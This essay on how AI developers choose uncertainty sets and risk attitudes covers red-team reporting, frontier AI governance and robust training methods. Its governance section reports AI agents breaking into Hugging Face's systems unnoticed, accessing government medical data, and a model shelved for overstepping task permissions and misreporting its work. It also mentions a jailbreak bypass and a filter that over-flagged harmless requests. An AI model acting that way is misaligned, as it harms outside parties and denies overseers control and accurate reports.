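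Another reason for caution is that nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas the developer of a hosted model can block a newly discovered attack or withdraw the model. A developer who relies on an estimate of likely attacks therefore has fewer chances to correct it after an open-weight release.

A worst-case result does not measure how likely a failure is or what people lose by preventing it. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Decoder reported that the dispute concerned a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had described, which Anthropic called an edge case involving only routine defensive work. Willison (2026) quoted the objection that removing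 this capability would also make the model worse at fixing bugs.

Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Decoder noted that the filter also flagged harmless requests more often during everyday programming. Treating one bypass as decisive therefore burdened many users, both during the suspension and afterwards. That burden might have been justified if the bypass had enabled serious attacks, but the existence of the bypass was not enough to show that it had.

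For harms that are severe and hard to reverse, a developer has good reason to set a budget that covers the strongest plausible attacker and require no serious failures within it. For frequent harms that the developer can detect and repair, expected harm is a better guide because it also counts the harmless requests that safeguards block. A developer can use both approaches, but has to decide in advance which harms each one covers.

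### What a report should state

For a reader to work out how much risk a developer accepted, a report on a red-team exercise should state:

- the limit on each of the five resources, including the number of testers and their experience
- which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, and whether they could use other models or tools
- what counted as a serious failure, and who judged it
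- success rates per attempt and per scenario at several budgets, and whether attackers could learn from earlier attempts
- the verdict rule and its threshold, and whether the developer fixed them before seeing the results
- the assumed number and mix of attackers, if the verdict depends on them
- the baseline for any claim about marginal risk
- how many legitimate requests the safeguards blocked

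Leaving out a single item, such as the attempt budget, can hide most of the risk tolerance. Suppose a developer releases any model with an attack success rate of at most 5% within the budget, and that attempts are independent. With a budget of 100 attempts, this limit allows a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt, and about 13 of the 1,000 attackers in the earlier example would succeed. With a budget of 10 attempts, it allows about 0.5% per attempt, and about 91 would succeed.

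## Who should choose the set

Even if a developer publishes the attacker budget, the tolerated failure rate and every other setting, people can object that someone else should have chosen them. In the hospital example, the choice between models A and B could fall to the company that trains them, the hospital that operates one, the doctor who uses it, the patients who depend on it, or a regulator. They may disagree even if they accept the same evidence, because they face different losses.

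### Defaults as value judgements

An engineer who keeps a customary setting, such as 95% confidence or a perturbation budget of 8/255, may be making a value judgement without realising it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

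Suppose that wrongly accepting a hypothesis does $c$ times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. To minimise expected harm, a person should accept it only if the probability that it is false is below

$$\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

A limit of 5% is right when $c$ is 19, and a limit of 1% when $c$ is 99. Someone who uses 5% in every project acts as if $c$ were always 19. A statistical confidence level sets a long-run error rate, not the probability that a hypothesis is false, but choosing one involves the same comparison of mistakes. Rudner quotes a 1951 statistics textbook whose author admits that the customary levels became established without rigid theoretical justification. With 100 records, a 95% coverage rule leads to A and a 99% rule leads to B, so a developer who keeps the software's default still chooses between A and B.

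One objection is that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others. Rudner replies that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about that probability. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

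The objection is even weaker against developers, because they deliver a trained network, and training has already fixed the balance between common and rare conditions. A developer could train several networks, publish their losses and let the hospital pick, but the developer would still decide which networks to train and which conditions to test. Rudner's argument therefore applies to developers, although it does not establish whose values they should use.

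### The case for each candidate

*Developers* know the most about the model and can compare many uncertainty sets before training, but they may bear only part of the loss. Suppose a developer has to compensate patients but would go bankrupt at a loss of 5. If $q$ is the share of cases from condition 5, the developer loses $1 + 4q$ on average with A and 4 with B. The developer prefers A until $q$ reaches 75%, although A is worse for patients on average when $q$ is above 30%. Bad publicity can have the opposite effect. If it turns each loss of 11 into a loss of 21 for the developer, the developer switches to B at a share of 15%, and at the nominal share of 20% patients get the model with the higher average loss.

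*Operators*, such as hospitals, know their own patients and equipment. If each of the five hospitals knows which condition it will face, four will choose A and one will choose B, for an average loss of 1.6. A central decision-maker who had to choose one model for all five would get an average loss of 3 with A or 4 with B. The advantage of letting hospitals choose disappears if they don't know which condition they will face.

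Users have the best claim to choose the set when they bear the consequences. Someone who invests their own savings can reasonably decide how much expected return to give up for safety. A doctor has a weaker claim, because patients bear most of the loss.

*People exposed to the harm* have the strongest interest in the decision but often cannot take part in it. A pedestrian, for example, doesn't know which self-driving car they will meet. Giving everyone a veto would not work, because patients in condition 5 would reject A and the other patients would reject B.

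*Regulators* can act for people who cannot negotiate for themselves and require companies to disclose information. They also have their own incentives, because the public may blame an official for the injuries a model causes but rarely for the benefits lost when the official blocks a model. An official who thinks only about the loss of 11 would choose B no matter how rare condition 5 was.

| Who chooses | Loss they bear | Information they have | How others can hold them to account |
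|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Some, through lawsuits and lost sales | The most about the model, less about its use | Lawsuits and lost customers, usually after the harm |
| Operator | Some, through liability and extra work | The most about local conditions | Complaints, lawsuits and inspections |
| User | All of it in private uses, little when others are at risk | Usually little about the model | Fairly, only if they had real control |
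| People exposed | Most | Often none beforehand | Not needed for risks only to themselves |
| Regulator | Almost none directly | Whatever companies disclose or officials can test | Courts and elected governments |

No candidate does best on all three tests, which is a reason to divide the decision among them.

### One decision or a thousand

It is often unclear whom an autonomous system makes decisions for. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the *moral proxy problem*. A self-driving car could stand in for the driver it replaces, or for a manufacturer or regulator who controls the behaviour of thousands of cars. Thoma argues that how cautious the car should be depends on which of them it stands in for.

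Suppose an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many human coordinators to choose the certain rescue, and considers this neither irrational nor immoral. A centre that stands in for a human coordinator should therefore be able to make the same choice.

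Now suppose a designer must choose one rule for 100 independent cases like this. Always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma argues that insisting on the certain rescue is unreasonably cautious from the designer's position.

Models A and B show the same reversal. Suppose the person choosing looks at the average loss in the worst fifth of outcomes, which is the CVaR at $\tau = 0.2$. For a single use, A scores 11 and B scores 4, so a cautious user picks B. A maker who oversees 1,000 independent uses looks at the average loss across all of them. For A this average has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of

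$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.13.$$

A's average is close to normally distributed, and the worst fifth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. A therefore scores about 3.2, below B's 4, so the maker picks A. The chance that A's average exceeds 4 is less than one in a trillion. The user and the maker apply the same rule with the same caution and differ only in how many uses they count together. The choice switches from B to A at a little over 30 uses.

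Thoma gives reasons for both positions. One reason to use the individual's attitude is that reasonable people differ about risk, and a liberal society often lets them decide for themselves. Another is that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only across thousands of cases. A reason to use the maker's attitude is that makers settle thousands of cases at once, and copying individual caution would almost certainly lead to worse results overall. But using the maker's attitude would also give companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make.

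Thoma concludes that designers have to pick one position, because a system cannot follow both when they recommend different actions. Designers usually program agents to maximise expected value, which tacitly adopts the maker's position. Robust training can tacitly adopt the user's instead, as when a developer minimises the CVaR of each separate use and so gives the system the caution of someone who will use it once.

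The averages also don't show who is harmed. Of the 1,000 uses of A, about 200 have a loss of 11. Everyone may do well in the long run if those losses fall on different people each time, but if they always fall on patients at the same hospital, those patients don't benefit from the good results elsewhere. Thoma sets aside the question of how risks are distributed, while a developer who uses group DRO has taken a position on it.

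In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it moves over. Across 100,000 independent cases, staying kills 300 people on average and moving over kills 200. Many drivers might still stay in their lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. But the driver is safe either way, so it is hard to see why the driver's attitude to risk should decide for the pedestrian and the people in the other car.

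### When every copy fails together

Thoma's argument assumes that the uses are independent. But copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and a faulty software update could put all of them in condition 5 on the same day. If all 1,000 uses fall in the same condition, A's average loss is 11 with probability 20% and 1 otherwise, as for a single use. Its worst-fifth average is again 11, so a cautious maker picks B.

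Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose that with probability $s$ all copies meet the same condition, and otherwise each copy meets its condition independently. Each use still has a 20% chance of condition 5. A's worst-fifth average over 1,000 uses is then

$$11s + 3.18(1-s).$$

| Chance that all copies meet the same condition | A's worst-fifth average | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 | A |
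| 5% | 3.6 | A |
| 10.5% | 4.0 | Tie |
| 50% | 7.1 | B |
| 100% | 11 | B |

A fairly small chance of a shared failure restores the case for B, and adding more uses does not weaken that case. Anyone who relies on averaging therefore needs evidence about how often failures happen together, and tests of a single copy cannot provide it.

Uncertainty about the probabilities has a similar effect. Thoma considers only systems that can assign precise probabilities to outcomes. Suppose instead that the share of condition 5 is 10% with probability 3/4 and 50% with probability 1/4, and that whichever share is correct applies to every use. Over 1,000 uses, A's average loss will be close to either 2 or 6. Its worst-fifth average is about 6, so a cautious maker again picks B. A maker or regulator overseeing many uses has less reason than an individual to worry about known, independent risks, but just as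 much reason to worry that the probabilities are wrong.

### Copying users or setting a standard

The question also arises for *AI agents*, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, distinguishes two ways to design them. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude that the developer sets or limits, and users choose among tools with different settings. Between these extremes, a developer might let an agent copy its user's attitude only within certain limits, or make it more cautious when the stakes are higher.

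The right design depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles your retirement savings and wins, leaving you slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If you avoid risk only to protect your money, you have lost nothing you value. If you also care about not taking such gambles, the adviser has harmed you despite the profit. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that caring about the gambles themselves favours proxy agents, while caring only about the money could allow an expert to set the risk attitude.

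They suggest investment funds as a model for off-the-shelf tools. A brokerage's hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014 show a conservative portfolio growing by 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and an aggressive one growing by 10.0% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. An investor can choose between them without understanding the mathematics. A hospital could likewise use a table of average and worst losses to choose between A and B without knowing what a KL radius is.

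Developers who offer such choices still have duties to users. Clatterbuck and colleagues derive these from the legal and moral idea of a *duty of care*, which requires people to take reasonable precautions against harm they can foresee. A developer who releases an agent without extensive testing is negligent. One who knows that an agent takes unreasonable risks and releases it anyway is reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues also recommend that developers publish each agent's track record and state clearly which consequences they will take responsibility for.

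Duties to other people can justify overriding a user's preferences. Suppose a passenger is very averse to being late. A self-driving car that copies this attitude might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to maximize the chance of arriving on time, which would endanger other people. For this reason, Clatterbuck and colleagues would let developers limit the attitudes that an agent can copy.

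When the developer doesn't know the user's attitude, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a carpool driver who finds the back seat belts broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to stop for repairs that make them late. By this principle, the default should be B. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that depriving people of a better outcome can also harm them. A user who would have chosen A loses 1 more on average with B, and ignoring that loss is itself very risk-averse.

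They conclude that developers' own attitudes to risk should have some influence, because developers share responsibility for what their agents do. Shared responsibility is a good reason to let a developer refuse to sell a product it considers reckless, but a weaker reason to let it expose others to more risk than they would accept. The source of the funding is relevant here.

Sharing responsibility can also leave the blame with someone who had little control. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash, and the test driver said she believed it was on. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. US investigators named the driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors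 charged only the driver, although it was Uber that had chosen the braking rule and knew how it worked.

### Who decides for frontier AI

For the most capable AI models, companies make most of these choices themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI may release a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous area only after safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development too. The thresholds concern what a model can do, but someone must still judge how much remaining risk is small enough, as Rudner described.

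The standard can also depend on what competitors do. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Without such conditions, the least cautious company could set the standard for the others.

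Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI tightened its security requirements in August 2026 because it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has passed a capability threshold. A company that acts only when this is more likely than not would change nothing, while one that wants to be 95% sure the model is below the threshold would treat it as above. OpenAI's wording is closer to the second rule but doesn't specify how sure the company needs to be.

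Companies can also reach different decisions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work on models later that month, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. The two companies had different models and safeguards, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either was wrong. But either decision could affect people outside both companies, who had no part in making it.

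In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model because it fell short of the company's own standard. OpenAI scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope and permissions of its task and for telling users what work it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

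OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is evidence that internal standards can work even when they are expensive to follow. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came just before the company's annual developer event and that some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI had set the standard, run the tests and judged the result itself. Jackson praises the decision and still argues that a private company should not be making it, because its competitors have strong incentives to ignore similar warnings.

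Recent incidents show why it matters who bears the loss and who has the information, as well as what the company intends. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later. Hugging Face had no say in how closely OpenAI monitored those models. OpenAI then paused new training for two weeks and added monitoring. According to Jackson, OpenAI also seems to have waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. A developer's main argument for choosing the set is that it knows the most about its models, and this argument is weaker when the developer learns of failures late or is slow to report them.

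European rules place more obligations on companies but leave much of the choice to them. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, agree to define in advance how they will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They usually use tiers of model capability, and they must include a safety margin. If they judge the risks unacceptable, they must not go ahead with the model as it is. The companies write the criteria and must provide technical documentation that EU officials can review, as CIO Dive explains.

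California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI says a risk is acceptable, a reader therefore has to check which definition it is using.

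Proposals for going further differ mainly in who would make the final decision. OpenAI wants leading companies to develop voluntary standards now, with or without government support. It also favours compatible international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

| Arrangement | Who sets the acceptable risk | What outsiders gain |
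|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The company | Whatever the company publishes |
| California's act | The company | Disclosure of how it manages risks |
| EU code | The company, within required procedures | Documents that officials can review |
| Voluntary industry standards | Companies together | A common standard, if companies keep to it |
| Government approval | The government | The power to refuse a release |

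Government approval makes most sense for failures that could harm many outsiders at once. Those people cannot choose a safer product, averaging over many uses does not protect them, and a company may be unable to compensate them afterwards. The argument is weaker when an agent books restaurants badly, because the user bears the loss and can change the settings. Approval would work poorly if officials had to rely entirely on the company's own tests.

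A government can limit the risk without choosing the training method. In the hospital example, a regulator might require an expected loss of at most 4.5 whenever condition 5 makes up 40% of cases or less. A fails, with a loss of 5, and B passes. A developer might also pass with a new model that has a loss of 2 in the four common conditions and 8 in condition 5. Its loss at the limit would be 4.4, and its average at the usual mix of cases would be 3.2, much closer to A's than to B's. The developer would have used its knowledge of the models to provide the protection the regulator chose, with a lower average loss than B's.

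## Asking for a risk attitude and training to it

Once it is clear who should choose the uncertainty set, the developer has to find out how cautious that person wants to be. Few people can name a CVaR level or a chi-square radius, but most can say which of two models they would rather use. The developer can offer a few of these choices, work out which risk measures fit the answers, and build the uncertainty set from those measures.

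### One round with models A and B

Suppose one manager is responsible for all five hospitals, accepts that the conditions are equally common, and takes the listed losses at face value. The developer assumes for now that the manager scores models by CVaR at some level $\tau$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Offer a choice between two loss profiles.
2. Rule out every $\tau$ that would have led to the other answer.
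3. Pick the next pair so that either answer would rule out much of the remaining range.
4. Stop when every remaining $\tau$ leads to the same model, or when the manager finds the options too close to call.
5. Build the set, train, show the manager the resulting losses, and ask again if they object.

The first choice is between A and B, which tie at $\tau = 2/3$, so a manager who prefers B has a $\tau$ below that. The second choice is between A and a model with a loss of 6 in every condition, which tie at $\tau = 0.4$. If the manager prefers A this time, $\tau$ is between 0.4 and 2/3. The matching set limits how common any case can become, and that limit is between 1.5 and 2.5 times the case's frequency in the data.

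The developer could also ask which constant loss would be as bad as A. An answer of 5 gives $\tau = 0.5$ immediately, but this question is harder to answer than a choice between two models. At any $\tau$ of 0.2 or less, A scores 11, so comparing A with constant losses cannot distinguish a level of 0.2 from one of 0.01. Distinguishing them would require a profile with a rarer bad outcome, such as a loss of 11 in 1% of cases.

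Before settling on a level, the developer should show what it leads to. Suppose they can also train the compromise model from the regulator example, which loses 2 in the four common conditions and 8 in condition 5, here called D:

| Model | Mean loss | Loss in condition 5 | CVaR at $\tau = 0.4$ | CVaR at $\tau = 0.5$ | CVaR at $\tau = 2/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3.2 | 8 | 5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
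| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

D is the best of the three when $\tau$ is between 0.6 and 0.8, so after the two answers either B or D could still be the best. The developer could then offer the manager a third choice, between A and a constant loss of 5. If the manager took the constant loss, $\tau$ would be below 0.5 and B would be the best. If the manager took A, the developer could ask about B and D directly.

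The manager may also look at the table and change their mind. Someone who rejected a loss of 11 might accept a loss of 8 in return for a mean 0.8 lower than B's. The developer can check the inferred level by holding back one comparison and seeing whether the level predicts the manager's answer to it.

### The worst case over every remaining attitude

A few answers usually leave many attitudes possible. In *preference-robust optimisation*, the developer takes the worst case over all of them. Delage and Li (2015), in *Minimizing risk exposure when the choice of a risk measure is ambiguous*, apply this to risk measures. Written for losses, the problem is

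$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; R(\ell_\theta),$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the uncertain loss of the model with parameters $\theta$. The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains every risk measure that has the general properties the person accepts, such as the coherence axioms, and agrees with all their answers.

Before the developer gives any answers, $\mathcal{R}$ includes the strict worst case, which is the most cautious measure and so determines the result. Each answer can remove some of the more cautious measures. The worst case over the coherent measures that remain is itself coherent and agrees with every answer, so the developer still trains against a single uncertainty set. For problems like choosing a portfolio, Delage and Li reduce the calculation to linear programs.

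In the example, CVaR rises as $\tau$ falls, so the worst case over levels from 0.4 to 2/3 is CVaR at 0.4, and the developer picks B. This adds caution that the manager didn't ask for. If the manager's true level is 0.65, D's CVaR at that level is 3.85 and B's is 4. The developer has then picked the slightly worse model and raised the mean loss from 3.2 to 4 because they didn't ask the manager more questions. Nobody can tell from the final set how much of its size came from the manager's caution and how much from the developer's uncertainty about it.

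In return, the method never recommends a model that the person would consider riskier than an available model with the same loss in every condition, such as B, provided that their true attitude is in $\mathcal{R}$.

The answers narrow the set faster if the person doesn't care where a loss falls. Suppose the developer drops the CVaR assumption and considers every coherent measure. The manager preferred A to a constant loss of 6, so no distribution in the set can give condition 5 a probability above 0.5, since $1 + 10 \times 0.5 = 6$. If the manager doesn't mind which hospital suffers a loss, the same limit applies to all five conditions, and the largest set that satisfies it is the one for CVaR at $\tau = 0.4$. Otherwise, the answer limits only condition 5. The adversary can still put all the probability on condition 1, where A′ has its loss of 11, so A′ scores 11.

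Delage and Li found the same difference in simulations. Their simulated investor scored portfolios by 90% of the mean loss plus 10% of the CVaR at $\tau = 0.2$. In each of 5,000 trials, they drew four companies at random from 335 in the S&P 500 share index and treated the last 13 weekly returns as equally likely. The investor gave the certain payoff equivalent to each of up to 500 random profiles. The method needed about ten answers to come close to the best portfolio when it assumed that only the distribution of returns mattered, and an impractical number without that assumption.

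The preference-robust portfolios were also more cautious in the simulations. In the week after each choice, their worst fifth of results was milder than that of portfolios chosen with the investor's true risk measure. Delage and Li consider this an advantage, because the method avoids large losses until the answers show that the investor can tolerate them.

Better questions can reduce the extra caution. Delage and Li chose their questions at random, but a developer who always asks about the middle of the remaining range halves it with each answer. If the range starts at 0.2 to 2/3, four answers would narrow it to a width of about 0.03.

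*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) extends this idea to attitudes that one number cannot describe. It uses *cumulative prospect theory*, a model of how people actually choose. In it, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, and distort probabilities, for example by giving rare events too much weight. The unknowns are three curves: one for how the person values gains and losses, one for how they distort the probabilities of gains, and one for how they distort the probabilities of losses.

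Zhang and colleagues approximate the curves with straight segments, so that each answer rules out some of the possible curves. They choose each question to shrink the set of remaining curves, and then take the worst case over that set. Their tests use simulated preferences and so provide no evidence of how well people would answer the questions. A score based on prospect theory also may not be coherent, and if it isn't, no uncertainty set reproduces it exactly.

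### Answers that mislead

People sometimes give contradictory answers. A manager might prefer a constant loss of 6 to A on Monday, and A to a constant loss of 5 on Friday. The first answer means that A scores at least 6, and the second that it scores at most 5. No risk measure fits both, so the linear program in Delage and Li's method has no solution. The developer can show the manager the two answers and ask which one to withdraw. If the manager stands by both, the developer could treat the risk attitude as variable and train for a range of levels.

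Some apparent contradictions come from the developer's assumptions. Suppose the manager considers A as bad as a constant loss of 5, and a model with losses of 1, 1, 1, 11 and 11 as bad as a constant loss of 6.5. The first answer implies $\tau = 0.5$ and the second implies a $\tau$ of about 0.73. No single CVaR level fits both answers, but they are consistent with giving the worst condition a weight of 40% and each of the others 15%. The developer should try a wider family of risk measures before deciding that the manager is confused.

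The way a developer presents a choice can also change the answer. Suppose the manager counts each unit of worsening twice as heavily as a unit of improvement. If the hospitals already use A, switching to B makes four conditions worse by 3 and one better by 7, which totals $7 - 2 \times 12 = -17$, so the manager keeps A. If they already use B, switching to A makes four conditions better by 3 and one worse by 7, which totals $12 - 2 \times 7 = -2$, so the manager keeps B. The developer would infer opposite attitudes from the same person. Showing total losses instead of changes may help, and so may asking the question both ways.

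Risk attitudes can also depend on the size of the stakes. Delage and Li quote a survey question in which a game-show contestant chooses among \$1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of \$5,000, a 25% chance of \$10,000 and a 5% chance of \$100,000. The last option has the highest average, \$5,000, but many sensible people would take the cash. Their choice would be weak evidence of how they would weigh injuries to patients.

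Coherent risk measures cannot represent an attitude that changes with the stakes, because scaling every loss leaves their rankings unchanged. The entropic risk measure can represent such an attitude even when $\lambda$ is fixed. Someone with $\lambda = 15$ prefers A to B, but prefers B if every loss is ten times as large, because the value of $\lambda$ at which A and B tie rises from about 9.6 to 96. For this reason, Delage and Li make the scaling axiom optional and warn that an investor's answers may depend on how much money is at stake. A developer should therefore describe the choices in the units and quantities that the model will affect.

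### A model with an adjustable level

The developer may not know who will use the model, or may expect several users with different risk attitudes. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who trains a medical model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. Its method trains one network for a range of CVaR levels and lets the *operator*, here the doctor, pick the level at deployment.

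The network takes the level $\tau$ as an extra input. Let $h_\tau$ be the network at level $\tau$, and $L_i(h_\tau)$ its average loss in training domain $i$, such as one hospital. The CVaR here is the average loss over the worst fraction $\tau$ of domains, not of individual cases. (Singh and colleagues use $\lambda = 1 - \tau$, so their $\lambda = 1$ is the worst case.) For a distribution $Q$ over levels, the objective is

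$$J_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\big(L_1(h_\tau), \ldots, L_d(h_\tau)\big)\Big].$$

If the network were flexible enough to match the best model at every level, any $Q$ that covers all levels would work. A real network has limited capacity, so $Q$ affects which operators it serves well. Singh and colleagues argue that even a uniform $Q$ would be a guess about the operator, so they let the algorithm adjust it:

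1. Draw several levels from the current $Q$.
2. For each level, calculate the loss in every domain, the CVaR, and its gradient, which is the direction in which the network's parameters would raise it fastest.
3. Adjust $Q$ to make the average of these gradients as short as possible.
4. Draw new levels from the adjusted $Q$ and move the parameters a small step against their average gradient.
5. Repeat until the average gradient is close to zero.

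Step 3 looks for a direction that helps at every level. If the gradients at two levels conflict, a long average would mostly follow one and make the network worse at the other level. Singh and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a suitable step size, each update improves the network at one or more levels without making it worse at any.

They also prove that the extra loss at the operator's level shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{m}$, where $n$ is the number of examples per domain and $m$ the number of levels drawn. Their proof requires the score to be linear in the domain losses. CVaR meets this condition only at $\tau = 1$, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the method as they used it.

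The experiments compare each network, at every level, with one trained for that level alone. The network's largest shortfall is its *maximum regret*. On simulated data from 250 training domains with two opposite trends, the adjustable network's maximum regret was 0.87, compared with 2.01 for a network trained on the worst domain and 6.18 for one trained on the average. In a separate comparison, maximum regret was 0.56 when $Q$ was adjusted and 0.94 when $Q$ was uniform.

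A test on real data used hourly bicycle rentals, with the four seasons of one year for training and the next year for testing. The adjustable network's maximum regret was 0.42, compared with 0.66 for worst-domain training, 0.72 for a uniform $Q$ and 4.81 for average training. At the most cautious levels, it beat networks trained specifically for those levels. Singh and colleagues attribute this to CVaR discarding data from the easier domains. The adjustable network can still use that data through what it learns at neighbouring levels.

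The third test used handwritten digits in red or green. The network had to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The digit's shape indicated the correct label 75% of the time, while the link between colour and label varied between domains. In seven of the ten training domains, red digits were nearly always labelled low.

| Training | Red always means low | Colour means nothing | Red always means high |
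|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Group DRO | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| V-REx (penalises differences between domains) | 72.7% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| Adjustable, uniform $Q$ | 96.0% | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| Adjustable, adapted $Q$ | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% |

The last row takes its first figure from the least cautious setting and the other two from the most cautious one, so it overstates how well the model would do for an operator who cannot predict the environment. Singh and colleagues advise operators to choose the average setting if they expect familiar domains and a cautious one if they are unsure. The operator's choice therefore reflects a belief about where the model will be used as well as an attitude to risk.

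Adjusting the level also cannot protect against a danger that is missing from every training domain. When Singh and colleagues trained the adjustable network only on two domains where red usually meant low and tested it on one where red usually meant high, it was right 28.4% of the time. Adding V-REx's penalty raised this to 71.4%, so the developer's choice of penalty mattered more than any level the operator could choose.

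Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes operators know how risk-averse they are, but operators may struggle to say. They suggest asking for preferences at deployment, which might produce a range of likely levels of risk aversion instead of a single one. The pairwise choices above are one way to ask. The method also needs more computation than ordinary training, because each update covers many levels.

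### Asking before the solver runs

For decisions such as purchasing, the person responsible can often state their risk attitude before anyone solves the problem. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RobustOPT*, describe a system that uses language models to turn a written description into a robust optimisation problem and a program to solve it. If the description doesn't specify the protection wanted, the system asks the user to choose.

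In one example, a manufacturer must buy 20 interchangeable parts from four suppliers before the prices are settled. The manufacturer knows each supplier's price range but must decide whether to protect against all four charging their highest prices at once. One uncertainty set includes that case, while another keeps the same ranges but limits the combined increase.

The best order can depend on whether all four suppliers' prices can peak together. Suppose the first supplier normally charges 9 per part and the others 10, and each price can rise by up to 4. If all four can peak together, the best order takes all 20 parts from the first supplier, for a worst-case cost of 260. If the four increases can total at most 8, the best order takes five parts from each supplier, for a worst-case cost of 235. At normal prices, the even split costs 195 and the single-supplier order costs 180, so in this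 example the smaller uncertainty set leads to the order that costs more when prices don't rise.

Whether to exclude the case where all four suppliers' prices peak together depends partly on facts. If the suppliers all buy steel from the same mill, this may well happen, and a manufacturer who wants to exclude it needs evidence that it won't.

Jin and colleagues report a similar effect in a task with 20 blocks of service to divide among five sites. When the factors that drive costs could not all reach their limits together, the best plan had a worst-case cost of 8,389 yuan. The same plan's worst-case cost was 10,336 yuan if all the factors could reach their limits at once, and moving 7.77 of the 20 blocks between sites reduced that worst-case cost to 9,761 yuan.

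The system solved all 40 fully specified test problems on the first attempt. It asked for clarification in all four further runs that did not specify the protection. Users can also change prices or lock in orders they have already placed, then solve again. All 16 such revisions in the tests gave the best possible result.

A program can find the right answer and still encode the chosen set incorrectly, so the system also compares the program with the original problem at many other decisions. Jin and colleagues tested this on 211 problems in which they had planted errors. Comparing only the optimal values caught 136 of the errors, comparing many decisions caught 181, and using both checks caught 192. In one portfolio problem, the program reported a guaranteed return of 13.654 when the true guarantee was 13.196. The portfolio was correct, but the investor would have accepted more risk than they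 had agreed to.

These checks start from the mathematical problem the user approved, so they cannot detect a requirement missing from it. In some cases the approved problem left out a rule that was in the user's description, such as a limit on the number of transport modes, and only a separately written version exposed the omission. Jin and colleagues used only constructed tasks and left long-term studies of how practitioners make and revise these choices to future work.
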